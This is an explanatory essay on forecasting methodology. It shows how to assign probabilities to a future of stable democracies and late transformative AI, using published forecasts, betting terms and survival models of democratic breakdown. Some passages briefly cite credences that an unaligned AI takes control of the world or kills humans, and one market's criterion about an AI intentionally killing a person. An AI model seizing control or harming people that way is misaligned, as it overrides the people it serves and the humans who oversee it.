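# Assigning credences to joint scenarios of political stability and delayed transformative AI

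## What it means to give a probability to a joint scenario

A joint scenario is a description of the future that is true only if several conditions are all met. Much long-range planning assumes one such scenario, in which today's democracies stay democracies, no war, pandemic or economic collapse upsets the world, and transformative AI arrives late or never. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A forecaster expresses how likely the scenario is as a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. The arithmetic is simple, but it is much harder to be sure which claim the credence applies to, as a forecast that Peter Wildeford published in 2023 illustrates.

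### One forecaster's division of the future

Wildeford was then co-chief executive of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works with foundations and non-profits, and he also did paid work as a forecaster. Wildeford (2023), in *AMA*, an online session of readers' questions, split the possible states of the world at the end of 2100 into seven outcomes:

| State of the world at the end of 2100 | Credence |
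|---|---|
| Broadly like today's, with no explosive economic growth and no existential disaster | 73% |
| An unaligned AI, acting on its own initiative, controls the world | 9% |
| Good for humans, but with some other moral disaster, such as widespread abuse of digital minds | 6% |
| Aligned AI and a really great future | 5% |
| A dictatorship that someone set up by misusing AI controls the world | 4% |
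| Humans are extinct from some other cause, such as nuclear weapons, a biological disaster or something unforeseen | 2% |
| Humans are extinct because of an unaligned AI | 1% |

An existential disaster is one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An AI is unaligned if its goals do not match those of the people it should serve.

The seven figures sum to 100% because the outcomes form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them must come true. Since the outcomes don't overlap, their probabilities can be added. Wildeford gives 9% to an unaligned AI ruling the world and 1% to one having killed everyone, so the credence that one or the other is true is 10%. A reader in the same discussion objected that rule by a rogue AI is pretty much an existential catastrophe even if people survive it. The outcomes also cover every possibility, so anyone who finds 73% too high has to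 raise at least one of the other six figures.

Wildeford's 73% is his credence in a broader outcome than a stable world with late AI. He requires only that the world of 2100 resemble the world of 2023 in the way that 2023 resembled 1946. Between 1946 and 2023, the European empires dissolved, the Soviet Union became a superpower and collapsed, and dozens of countries gained or lost democratic government. A century with that much political upheaval would still count as "broadly like now", so the 73% includes many worlds in which democratic stability fails.

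The growth condition is loose as well. Wildeford's example of explosive growth is world output rising by more than 30% a year. A draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI as AI that drives world output to grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. At 30% a year the world economy doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. If AI raised growth to 10%, output would double about every seven years. That is faster than the world economy has ever sustained, but it would still fall short of explosive growth by the growth test alone.

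The 73% also does not require AI to be late. In another answer from the same session, *Re existential security, what are your AGI timelines*, Wildeford gave dates for "minimal menace" AI, the researcher Caroline Jeanmaire's term for AI capable of causing existential risk autonomously. He put the probability at 5% before 2035, 20% before 2041, 50% before 2054 and 80% before 2400. The probability that such AI exists by 2100 is therefore at least 50%, but the six outcomes other than "broadly like now" total only 27%. Together, the two answers imply that at least 23 of the 73 percentage points must go to worlds that contain such AI and still look broadly normal, and that the probability of a broadly normal world without it is at most 50%.

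Wildeford called the breakdown very tentative and said his views were incomplete and in flux, so the exact figure of 23 deserves little weight. But the gap is too large to be a rounding error. He evidently thought it quite possible for a dangerous kind of AI to arrive without either wrecking the world or causing explosive growth.

He does not appear to have published a revision of the whole breakdown. In April 2026 he discussed AI forecasting on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and argued that AI is neither a bubble nor a normal technology, which is at most a change of emphasis. There is better reason to think that his dates are out of date. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups of forecasters against 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly all had expected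 slower progress. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about geopolitics, were among those who underestimated it most. This finding bears directly on a figure like 5% before 2035, but less directly on the 73%, because much of that already consisted of worlds with powerful AI.

### Marginal and conditional probability

Wildeford's dates express marginal probabilities, which are the probabilities of one condition whatever happens to the others. He explicitly called his distribution unconditional, meaning that it allows for the possibility that humanity dies out first, that war or some other disaster severely delays AI, or that government policy slows it down.

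He also gave a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. He wrote that if minimal menace AI exists by the end of 2070, there is a 28% chance that an existential disaster attributable to it follows within the next hundred years. This is written P(disaster | AI by 2070) = 0.28, where the bar means "given". Multiplying it by the probability of such AI by 2070 gives the probability that both happen. He put the probability of such AI at 0.5 or more, so the result is at least 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14. The three outcomes in his table in which an AI, or a dictator using AI, takes over or kills everyone also add up to 14%. The match is partly luck, because the periods differ (the 28% covers disasters as late as 2170), but it suggests that he based both answers on roughly the same view of the future.

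Conditional questions are easy to confuse with ordinary ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, contrasts asking whether the Democrats will win the next election with asking how a Democratic win would affect the chances of a stock market crash. He reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and he puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. One difficulty is that a conditional probability need not reflect any causal effect. A weakening economy, for example, might help the opposition win and later bring on a crash. The probability of a crash given an opposition win would then be higher than the marginal probability of a crash, even if the new government did nothing to cause one. This distinction matters a great deal to someone deciding how to vote, but it doesn't affect the calculation of a joint scenario's probability,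 which needs only the association between the two events.

### The chain rule

The rule that turns separate judgments into the probability of a joint scenario is the chain rule. For three conditions A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

A family is planning a Saturday lunch in the garden. The lunch succeeds if the day is dry (A), the cousins come (B) and there is enough food (C). The forecast gives a 70% chance of a dry day. The cousins are 90% likely to come if it is dry and 40% likely if it rains. There is an 80% chance of enough food if they come, and there will certainly be enough if they don't. The probability of a successful lunch is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 50%.

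Multiplying the marginal probabilities instead gives too low an answer. The marginal probability that the cousins come is 75% (0.7 × 0.9 for dry days plus 0.3 × 0.4 for wet ones), and the marginal probability that the food is enough is 85%. Multiplying 0.7, 0.75 and 0.85 gives about 45%. This ignores that dry weather makes the cousins likelier to come, which pushes the estimate down, and that their coming makes the food likelier to run out, which pushes it up. The two errors partly cancel in this example, but they need not in general.

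The order of the conditions does not affect the answer. One could start with the probability that the cousins come (75%) and multiply it by the probability that the day is dry given that they come (84%). The result, 0.75 × 0.84 = 0.63, is the same as 0.7 × 0.9. A forecaster can therefore use whichever order makes the conditional probabilities easiest to judge.

A joint scenario can never be more probable than its least probable condition, because every future in which all the conditions hold is also one in which that condition holds. This bound provides a consistency check that doesn't require a view on how the conditions depend on one another. Wildeford's dates leave at most a 50% chance that minimal menace AI has not appeared by 2100. If late AI means no such AI by then, someone who accepts those dates cannot consistently give a stable world with late AI more than 50%, however robust they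 believe democracy to be.

The true figure on those dates would be lower, and by more than one might expect, because in some of the worlds where AI comes late, a war or another disaster delayed it, and the disaster already rules those worlds out of the scenario. The last factor in the chain has to be the probability of late AI given that democracies have survived and nothing terrible has happened. An unconditional timeline doesn't give that probability.

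### Whether such numbers mean anything

Some critics think that people should not attach probabilities to such outcomes. In the autumn of 2026 they were responding to a remark by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) objects that most non-technical people who hear such a figure from someone in that position take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), by the economist and columnist Tim Harford, mocks making up a number when the question has too many strands to keep in one's head.

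Gold is right about the track record, and the same point applies to any forecast for 2100, which nobody can score soon enough to be useful. But a credence, unlike a measured frequency, expresses how strongly a particular person believes something, and hence roughly what odds that person should accept in a bet on it. Two people can hold very different credences even if neither has miscounted anything.

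Stating the belief as a number, rather than in words, also makes it easier to criticize. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. They apparently meant less than even odds, but President Kennedy thought they meant better odds. If Wildeford had written only that the world would probably stay fairly normal and that dangerous AI might well arrive by mid-century, readers could not have worked out that the first claim had to include much of the probability of the second.

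What remains of Gold's objection is that people should be honest about where a probability comes from, and the parts of a joint scenario rest on different kinds of evidence. Wars and democratic breakdowns have happened often enough for people to count the cases, but transformative AI has never happened. A single probability for the whole scenario combines both kinds of evidence without showing how much it depends on each.

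### Forecast, planning case and assumption

People also use scenarios without giving them probabilities, and mixing up the different uses causes a good deal of confusion. Wildeford's 73% is a forecast of how likely a certain kind of world is, and events could count as evidence against it.

A planning case is a scenario that planners work through to see how their organisation would cope. Herman Kahn developed the technique for the US military at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, writing stories as if people in the future had written them. Pierre Wack brought it to the oil company Shell in 1971, two years before the oil shock made many other firms take an interest. In the version most closely associated with Shell, planners sketch seven to nine small scenarios and reduce them to two or three, chosen for being plausible and uncomfortable. They often leave out probabilities on purpose, since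 managers who see them tend to prepare only for the likeliest case. Having three planning cases doesn't imply that each has a one-in-three chance, because the cases may overlap and the actual future may resemble none of them.

An analyst who assumes that the world stays stable and AI comes late is working out what would follow if that scenario held. The conclusion can be sound even if the scenario is very unlikely. Suppose a pension fund has a 90% chance of meeting its promises in 2050 if the world stays stable and AI is late, and a 50% chance otherwise. A trustee who gives the scenario a credence of 40% should put the fund's overall chance at 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66%. The 90% is correct if the scenario holds, but the pensioners care about the overall chance.

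The stable world with late AI deserves separate attention because many people assume it without saying so. A finance ministry sets out spending for the 2040s, a demographer projects the population of 2070, a student begins ten years of medical training, and a campaigner works towards a law that might pass in twenty years. Each of them relies on institutions persisting, no catastrophe occurring, and human work keeping roughly its present economic value. Official projections seldom include a credence that all these conditions will hold. Corporate planners used to speak of the "official future", which was usually an extrapolation of current trends, and extrapolating from the last few decades leads to roughly this scenario.

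If the assumption fails, it fails for all of these people at once. A ministry can often absorb one bad projection because others turn out better than expected, but not when every projection rests on the same assumption. This is a good reason to want a credence in the scenario, but assigning one requires sharper terms than "broadly like now". Suppose three members of the European Union ceased to be democracies by 2045 while the world economy grew at 10% a year. Some people would call that world stable with late AI and others would not, so their credences would differ even if they agreed about everything that was going to happen.

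## Turning "stable" and "delayed" into conditions that can be checked

People who want to score a forecast or settle a bet have to write down in advance which events would make the prediction false. Several have done this for something close to the stable world with late AI. Metaculus, a website that gathers and scores forecasts from the public, has two such questions. The economist Bryan Caplan has a bet running with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and in February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered one to the blogger Scott Alexander. The credences that nothing drastic happens run from 5% to at least 83%, and a good part of that spread comes from differences in the terms rather than disagreement about the future.

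### The terms

The plainest joint scenario among them is in Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence...* (2024), which also rules out a major global conflict. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Both conditions have to hold until 1 January 2050. In autumn 2024 the median forecast was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A year later the median, from 99 forecasters, was again 5%.

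The other question, Metaculus' *Will the world remain "normal" through 2030, according to specified criteria?*, is closer to Wildeford's "broadly like today's". The community forecast was 54% in January 2025, with 114 forecasters. It fell to 50% a little later, with 117 forecasters, and had risen to 70% by autumn 2025.

The resolution criteria for each question, not its title, specify which events count. The titles don't specify how many people a conflict must kill to be "major", what an AI must do to be AGI, or what "normal" rules out. Without the criteria, nobody can compare the 5% or the 70% closely with anything else.

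Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the exact terms of their bet. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, real gross world product (the world's output after inflation) is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The bet has a threshold on each side because Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the economy dramatically but is undecided whether the change will be good or bad.

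DeBoer offered to bet $5,000 that the US economy would still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a market on a site where people trade forecasts for play money, reproduces his 17 conditions, all of which must hold for him to win. Unemployment must be no higher than 18%. Output must lie between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, and the S&P 500 share index between 60% below and 225% above. No Bureau of Labor Statistics occupational category may lose half its jobs. The other conditions set limits on measures such as inflation, profit margins, programmers' wages and inequality.

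| Specification | Last date | What makes "normal" fail | Number of conditions | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2050 | 1 January 2050 | AGI or a major global conflict | 2 | Metaculus |
| Metaculus, "normal" | Start of 2030, though the title says "through 2030" | A breach of the criteria | Not in the title | Metaculus |
| Caplan–Karnofsky | End of 2044 | World output at four times or half its 2024 level in any year | 2 | Caplan |
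| DeBoer's offer | 14 February 2029 | Any US indicator out of range | 17 | Mostly official statistics |

### How wide the thresholds are

World output has to grow about 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years, since 4^(1/20) ≈ 1.072. At 3% a year, it would reach 1.8 times its 2024 level. At 7%, it would reach 3.9 times that level, and Caplan would still win, although the world economy would have grown at more than twice its usual rate for two decades. At 10%, as in the example of a Europe that loses three democracies, output would reach 6.7 times its 2024 level and Karnofsky would win.

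The lower threshold is just as extreme. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period of human history. Those periods include both world wars, the 1918 influenza pandemic and the Great Depression. If he is right, a repeat of any of these would leave the world "normal" by the terms of the bet. A planner who assumes that no major global shock occurs presumably means to exclude such events.

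The bet also tests the level of output, not its growth rate. Suppose output grows at 3% a year until 2041 and then by 30% in each of the next three years. By 2044 it is 3.6 times its 2024 level, so Caplan collects his $1,000 even though growth has become explosive. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes his older wager with Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to speed up growth enormously. Barnett wins that bet if output exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% in any single year before 2043. With steady growth of 8% a year, Caplan would lose to Karnofsky but beat Barnett. He has thus bet against two kinds of transformation, either of which could happen without the other.

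DeBoer's limit on labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, is stricter than his limit on output. He loses if output rises by more than 35% in three years, or about 10.5% a year. He also loses if productivity rises by more than 20% over the three years, or about 6.3% a year, or by more than 8% in any one year. Unless Americans start working far longer hours, an AI boom would breach the productivity limit well before the output limit, so the output limit adds very little to the conditions.

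His unemployment threshold is high by historical standards. The US rate reached about 15% during the 2020 pandemic and has not reached 18% since the Great Depression. Grilo (2025), in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, records a bet that US unemployment in 2027 will be below 8%. The rate passed 8% in the mid-1970s, the early 1980s, the years after the 2008 financial crisis and 2020, so an ordinary bad recession could decide that bet. Both bettors might have the same view of AI and still give very different probabilities for the two thresholds.

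In a reply to a post by the economist Arnold Kling, deBoer said he had found it hard to set thresholds that a catastrophe unrelated to AI would not cross. This complicates a bet about AI, but it isn't a problem when estimating the probability of a stable world with late AI, because a depression ends the stability whatever caused it.

Thresholds can also be much too low. A small Manifold market on the next worldwide crisis has written criteria for each kind of crisis it lists. Traders gave a 57% probability that none would happen by the end of 2029. One listed crisis is an AI system intentionally killing a human without being explicitly tasked to do so. A single death could therefore count as the next worldwide crisis, while a world war might not count under the Caplan–Karnofsky terms.

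### What a few more years do

How likely the same conditions are to hold depends on the horizon. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning the bet over three years, apart from a worry about how broadly to read the occupational categories, but thought many or all of the benchmarks would fail over six or eight years. Kling, who is not an AI sceptic, also pointed out that deBoer could win the bet and still be wrong about AI.

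In a reply quoted in *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, Alexander said that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that effects this large might take a few years more. He declined the 2029 date but offered to make the same bet for 2036. DeBoer saw this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). The bet remained unsettled.

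The complaint may be fair to people who predict mass unemployment within a couple of years, but it doesn't fit Alexander's forecasts. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), he put the chance of AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2034. He gave a 25% chance that AI would actually be doing half of those jobs less than three years after that. Both steps would have to go fast for AI to be doing half of knowledge work by early 2029. If the two were independent, the chance would be about 0.25 × 0.25, or 6%. They probably aren't independent, and much less disruption than that could breach one of deBoer's limits, but Alexander can consistently hold these forecasts and decline a three-year bet at even money.

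A longer horizon can greatly lower a scenario's probability even if the yearly risk of failure stays constant. If a scenario has the same probability h of failing each year, the probability that it survives n years is (1 − h)^n. When the "normal" question stood at 70%, about four years remained until the start of 2030, which implies a yearly risk of about 8%. At that risk, the probability of surviving until 2050 is about 12%. The actual 5% is for different conditions, and a constant risk is a crude assumption for a technology that is advancing quickly, but the 70% and 5% forecasts are much more consistent than they look.

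The question's title doesn't match its dates. Under the same model, if "through 2030" meant to the end of that year, the extra twelve months would lower 70% to about 64%. The model also explains part of the rise during 2025. Because the end date is fixed, each uneventful month removes some of the risk, which alone would have raised the forecast from 50% in early 2025 to about 55% by autumn. The other 15 points must come from people changing their minds or new people joining.

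Terms can also differ on whether a condition must hold throughout the period or only at its end. DeBoer's unemployment condition applies on 14 February 2029, so a spike in 2027 would not count against him if it had passed by then. The pandemic spike of 2020, for example, had mostly passed by the end of that year. For Karnofsky, one extraordinary year is enough, even if the world has fully recovered by 2044.

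### How many conditions there really are

DeBoer listed 17 conditions, but one of them is really many conditions, one for each occupational category. Traders on Manifold argued over what he meant by an occupational category. The US classification has 23 major groups, such as healthcare support, and 867 detailed occupations, such as interpreters and translators. Kling worried that some tiny sub-category might shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000 and lose deBoer the bet for no interesting reason.

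Suppose each category has a one in a thousand chance of losing half its jobs within three years, independently of the rest. With 23 categories, the chance that at least one will is about 2%. With 867, it is 58%. These figures are only illustrative, because job losses are not independent and small occupations are more volatile than large groups. But an ambiguity in one word could turn deBoer from the clear favourite into the underdog. In Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, traders bet on each of the 17 conditions separately and gave this one the lowest probability of holding, 71%.

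Anyone writing conditions for a long-range scenario can easily pack several into one phrase. "No democracy in the European Union breaks down" is 27 conditions, one for each member state. "No war, pandemic or economic collapse" is at least three, and it doesn't specify how large each event must be to count.

### Who decides

DeBoer chose economic indicators because terms such as AGI have no scientific definition and, he thinks, let people change the criteria later. Caplan and Karnofsky's bet instead refers to output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", and Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it plausible that output crossed either threshold. Caplan must try to count production that official statistics miss, such as autonomous AIs building things in outer space that no human buys. He acknowledges that he is judging his own bet, and three named substitutes would take over if he died or became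 incapacitated.

"Plausible" is also a weaker standard than "more likely than not". If the statistics were disputed, it could be met even though output had not quadrupled. A forecaster pricing the bet has to allow for that possibility and for how Caplan would use his discretion.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager that leaves less to judgment. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per head is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho are on the other side. The two sides use one official data series and a neutral arbiter for disputes. They measure growth from the previous peak so that a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count as explosive growth. They also specify that "per head" counts only humans, in case statisticians ever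 include AIs in the population. These terms make cheating and honest confusion less likely, but MacAskill's side could be right and still lose if most of a transformed economy lies outside the official series.

### Democracy and late AI

None of the bets includes a condition about democracy. A US government could cancel elections, jail its opponents and close newspapers while all 17 of deBoer's indicators stayed in range, and world output might not change either. One trader on Manifold complained that the list had no entry for the Union dissolving, and another answered that deBoer would surely not object to adding one. That is probably right, since the economic conditions would likely fail too if the country dissolved. But a less dramatic breakdown of democracy could happen in worlds that meet every other condition. If someone gives the 17 conditions a 60% chance of being met, and thinks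 democracy would survive in 90% of the worlds that meet them, the joint probability falls to 54%.

The bets measure AI's effects on the economy, so they test only indirectly whether AI is late. Alexander gives only even odds that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to do 90% of them. On his dates, a forecaster who defines transformative AI by ability and sets the cut-off at the end of 2034 would give "late" about 50%. One who defines it as AI doing half of knowledge work must give "late" a higher probability, because the ability has to come first. At the other extreme, in July 2026 Metaculus put the arrival of the first "weakly general" AI system at September 2027, and by that definition AI will be late only if most forecasters are badly wrong. Alexander's dates also assume no nuclear war and no international pause in AI research, which are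 part of the stability that a joint scenario needs. One can't multiply probabilities based on those dates by a separate probability of peace without keeping track of what each already assumes.

### Why a bet bounds a credence

The stakes of a bet determine a break-even probability. Let p be the probability that Karnofsky wins. He gains $5,000 with probability p and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − p, so his expected gain is 6,000p − 1,000, which is zero when p = 1/6, or about 17%. If each man cares only about the expected sum, Karnofsky's credence in a feast or a famine must be at least 17% and Caplan's at most 17%, which means Caplan gives at least 83% to neither happening.

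Those are loose bounds. The bet is consistent with credences of 18% for Karnofsky and 16% for Caplan, but also with 90% for Karnofsky and 1% for Caplan. Similarly, the terms of the MacAskill–Moll wager list an "implied probability" of 20% for fast growth because the stakes are $60,000 against $240,000. That 20% is the break-even probability, which need not be anyone's credence.

Even the bounds hold only if a dollar is worth the same whoever wins. The Caplan–Karnofsky stakes rise with consumer prices, which preserves their purchasing power, but the money may still matter less to a richer winner. If $5,000 in an economy four times as large matters half as much to Karnofsky as it does now, he needs 2,500p to exceed 1,000(1 − p), and his break-even probability rises from 17% to 29%. Caplan addressed this problem in his bet with Barnett by setting the stakes in S&P 500 shares, because he thought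 $2,000 would be a trivial sum if Barnett turned out to be right.

In the extreme case, the winner of a bet cannot collect at all. Caplan (2017) describes a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that unaligned AI will soon end the world. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before 2030. Ignoring the delay between payments, the bet breaks even at a 50% chance that AI ends the world by then. But the bet is also a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which Yudkowsky needn't repay if the world ends. Someone short of cash might accept those terms without fearing AI at all. And if Caplan would otherwise have saved the $100 until 2030, he would lose that money if the world ended, with or without the bet, so his willingness to lend hardly limits how high his credence in that outcome could be.

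A bet can also serve as insurance. The economist Noah Smith, quoted in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, argues that the risk of a bet depends on what else the bettor owns. Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, accepts this and adds that much of what people own is never traded. A translator's future earnings are an example. A translator might bet on rapid AI progress at poor odds because the winnings would arrive just as translation work became scarce. Anyone who inferred the translator's credence from the stakes would then overestimate it.

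Caplan, in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, replies that if portfolios revealed beliefs, his critics should be able to inspect a stranger's investments and tell us what the stranger thinks. This is a good answer to the claim that portfolios are the better guide, but it doesn't answer Smith's point about bets. Caplan's case in *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* is more modest in one way, since he argues that bets clarify what people are arguing about and make error more expensive, but that a single bet proves nothing. He also holds that someone who refuses to bet at all knows, deep down, that they don't know what they're talking about. But refusing one set of terms is different from refusing to bet at all. We learn more about Alexander's expected dates from his refusal of 2029 and offer of 2036 than we would have from a flat yes or no.

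It is safest to ask bettors for their credences as well as their stakes. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt says he is betting partly as a hedge, to provide money for a cause if the market crashes. Marcus, who took the other side, puts Remmelt's chance of winning at about 4%, with most of that coming from accidents such as fraud or internal turmoil at one of the companies.

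## Estimating democratic stability and the absence of major shocks

None of those bets pays out when a democracy falls, so most forecasters who want a probability for that condition turn to history. They collect past cases that resemble the present one, calculate how often the event happened per year, and extend that rate to the forecast horizon. They use the same method for wars, pandemics and depressions. Part of the problem is that the method always produces an answer, even though two careful people can choose different past cases and get 43% and 99%.

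### From past cases to a yearly rate

Suppose a historian follows a group of democracies through 1,000 country-years (one country observed for one year is one country-year) and sees 10 breakdowns. The yearly rate h is 10/1,000, or 1%. By the formula that linked Metaculus' forecasts for 2030 and 2050, a country facing that rate survives T years with probability (1 − h)^T. From the end of 2026 to the end of 2050 is 24 years:

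| Yearly rate h | Chance of no failure in 24 years |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 89% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 2% | 62% |

The gap between 89% and 62% matters a good deal to a planner, but it is hard to detect in the historical record. It corresponds to the difference between 5 and 20 breakdowns per 1,000 country-years, and few groups of closely similar countries have that much history combined.

The crudest reference class, or group of past cases, for estimating the risk of democratic breakdown is every democracy in the world last year. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, rates countries with the help of more than 4,200 experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these ratings to count 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Zambia dropped out of the category during the year, according to the advocacy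 group Democracy Without Borders. Three in 87 is a yearly rate of about 3.4%. At that rate, a democracy has a 43% chance of lasting 24 years without interruption.

That figure is not a reasonable estimate for Denmark. It is uncertain even as an average, because Guyana, Mongolia and Nigeria moved from autocracy to democracy in the same year, and Nord and colleagues place all six countries in a "grey zone" where measurement error could put them on either side of the line. Some of the year's breakdowns and recoveries may therefore be noise. Allowing for that error, Nord and colleagues think the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

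### Rich countries with long democratic histories

A better reference class for the countries most planners have in mind would contain only rich, long-established democracies. The political scientist Daniel Treisman went further in *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) and estimated how the risk of breakdown varies with a country's characteristics. He used survival models, which here estimate a democracy's chance of ending in a given year from features including its age, income per head, economic growth, earlier breakdowns and how democratic its neighbours are. Higher income, faster growth and longer experience of democracy were all associated with lower risk.

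He then used the latest data available, mostly from 2018 to 2020, to estimate the yearly risk for a country like the United States under four definitions of breakdown. Carrying each rate forward unchanged for 24 years gives the last column:

| What counts as breakdown in the United States | Yearly rate | Chance of none in 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| It falls below 6 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to +10 | 0.04% | 99% |
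| V-Dem no longer classes it as a democracy | 0.07% | 98% |
| Freedom House, a non-profit, no longer rates it "free" | 0.6% | 87% |
| It stops being an electoral democracy on the Lexical Index, which records whether elections are competitive | 0.00002% | Over 99.999% |

The highest rate is 30,000 times the lowest, although the country and the method are the same. Most of the difference comes from the organisations' different criteria for democracy. A country whose government harasses newspapers and pressures judges could lose its "free" rating long before it stopped holding competitive elections.

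Treisman asks readers to treat the numbers as ballpark figures, but the smallest isn't reliable even as that. It implies one breakdown in five million years, estimated from 4,148 country-years of data. That much data can show that the rate is low, but a figure as low as one in five million has to come from the shape of the curve he fitted.

A simpler finding underlies all four estimates. Treisman reports that, leaving aside foreign occupation, no democracy has ever failed with an income above about $26,000 per head or after lasting more than 52 years. US income per head was $55,000 in 2018. A version of his article, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, appeared in a political science journal in 2023.

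This is good evidence that wealth and age protect democracies, but there are several reasons to hesitate before relying on a rate as low as 0.04%. A much higher rate could also produce a record with no failures. If 30 rich democracies were each observed for 30 years, an annual failure rate of 0.33%, about eight times Treisman's Polity figure, would still produce no failures about one time in twenty. Those 900 country-years also provide less evidence than 900 independent trials would, because nearly all of these countries shared the same few decades of peace and American protection.

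The income ceiling has also been rising. On both V-Dem's and Freedom House's measures, Hungary set the ceiling when it lost its democratic status in 2018. The richest failures on the other measures that Treisman lists were Malaysia in 2014, Poland in 2016 (which V-Dem demoted only from liberal democracy) and Turkey in 2018. These are all recent, partly because the world has been getting richer, so a country of middling rank today has an income that only the richest had in 1930. But a ceiling in dollars won't hold if what protects a democracy is being rich compared with other countries, or something that used to go along with wealth.

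Treisman writes that German democracy was 115 times more likely to fail in 1932 than American democracy was in 2018. Since the American figure is about 0.04 or 0.05%, the model put Germany's risk at around 5% in the year before Hitler took power. Chile's was 11% in 1972, the year before its coup. The model correctly rated both democracies as much more fragile than America's, but still gave each a high probability of surviving the year. A low yearly risk is therefore compatible with a collapse that historians later describe as long in the making.

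Treisman did check his approach against events. Using data up to 1999, and only income and a measure of how capable each state was, he predicted the number of breakdowns worldwide from 2000 to 2018:

| Definition | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Polity | 22 | 22 |
| Freedom House | 24 | 22 |
| Lexical Index | 30 | 31 |
| V-Dem | 19 | 40 |

Three of the four results are impressive, but with V-Dem's definition the model missed more than half the breakdowns. Adding growth and measures of fragility raised the prediction to 46, but he added them after seeing that result. These totals also consist mostly of failures in poorer and younger democracies. They are very weak evidence on whether the American rate is 0.04% or 0.4%, because either rate would most likely have produced no American failure in 19 years.

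One possible failure came soon afterwards, when the Polity team recorded the United States as no longer a democracy in 2020. Treisman excludes this case because he thinks the team departed from its own criteria and earlier practice, and he may well be right. But anyone who had used his rate in 2018 to set odds for a two-year bet on Polity's classification would have offered more than 1,000 to 1 against that change and lost.

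*Why Democracies Survive*, by Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao, makes a related case that rich and experienced democracies are resilient. Other scholars dispute the whole approach. Mounk (2022) replied in *The Danger is Real* that Brownlee and Miao were trying to revive a long-dead consensus. Treisman's evidence is too strong for that criticism to apply to him. Mounk's complaint about neglecting current trends is stronger, because survival models are based on a democracy's income and age, which don't change when a president ignores the courts.

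Treisman reasonably excludes foreign occupation, since it is little evidence of whether a democracy is internally sound. But Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium all stopped being democracies in 1940 in the sense that matters to someone planning for 2050. A forecaster who uses Treisman's rate for democratic stability must count invasion under war, or the estimate will omit it.

### The United States since 2025

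Treisman's figures predate Donald Trump's second term. V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, covers checks on the executive and the rule of law as well as elections. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the United States consistently scored 0.80 or more before 2017 and scored 0.57 in 2025. Nord and colleagues therefore reclassify the country from a liberal to an electoral democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. They describe the electoral parts of American democracy as stable for now.

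The condition "the United States remains a democracy by V-Dem's measure" therefore still held at the end of 2025, but "remains a liberal democracy" had already failed. That failure is somewhat uncertain, because the country is in the band where measurement error could return it to the higher category. V-Dem also recalculates its scores for all past years whenever it adds data, so forecasters should name the edition of the dataset if they want a condition that can be checked.

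The speed of the decline makes it hard to choose a reference class. Nord and colleagues found only six larger one-year drops anywhere since 2000. Five were military coups, in Burkina Faso, Fiji, Myanmar and twice in Thailand, and the other was the Tunisian president's seizure of power. Democracy has fared very badly in countries with drops like that, but Treisman found no failures at all among countries as rich and as long democratic as the United States. The United States now belongs to both groups, and we can't tell by counting cases which resemblance matters more. Treisman told an interviewer for the European Center for Populism Studies that he sees many parallels between Trump's tactics and those of modern autocrats who rule by controlling information.

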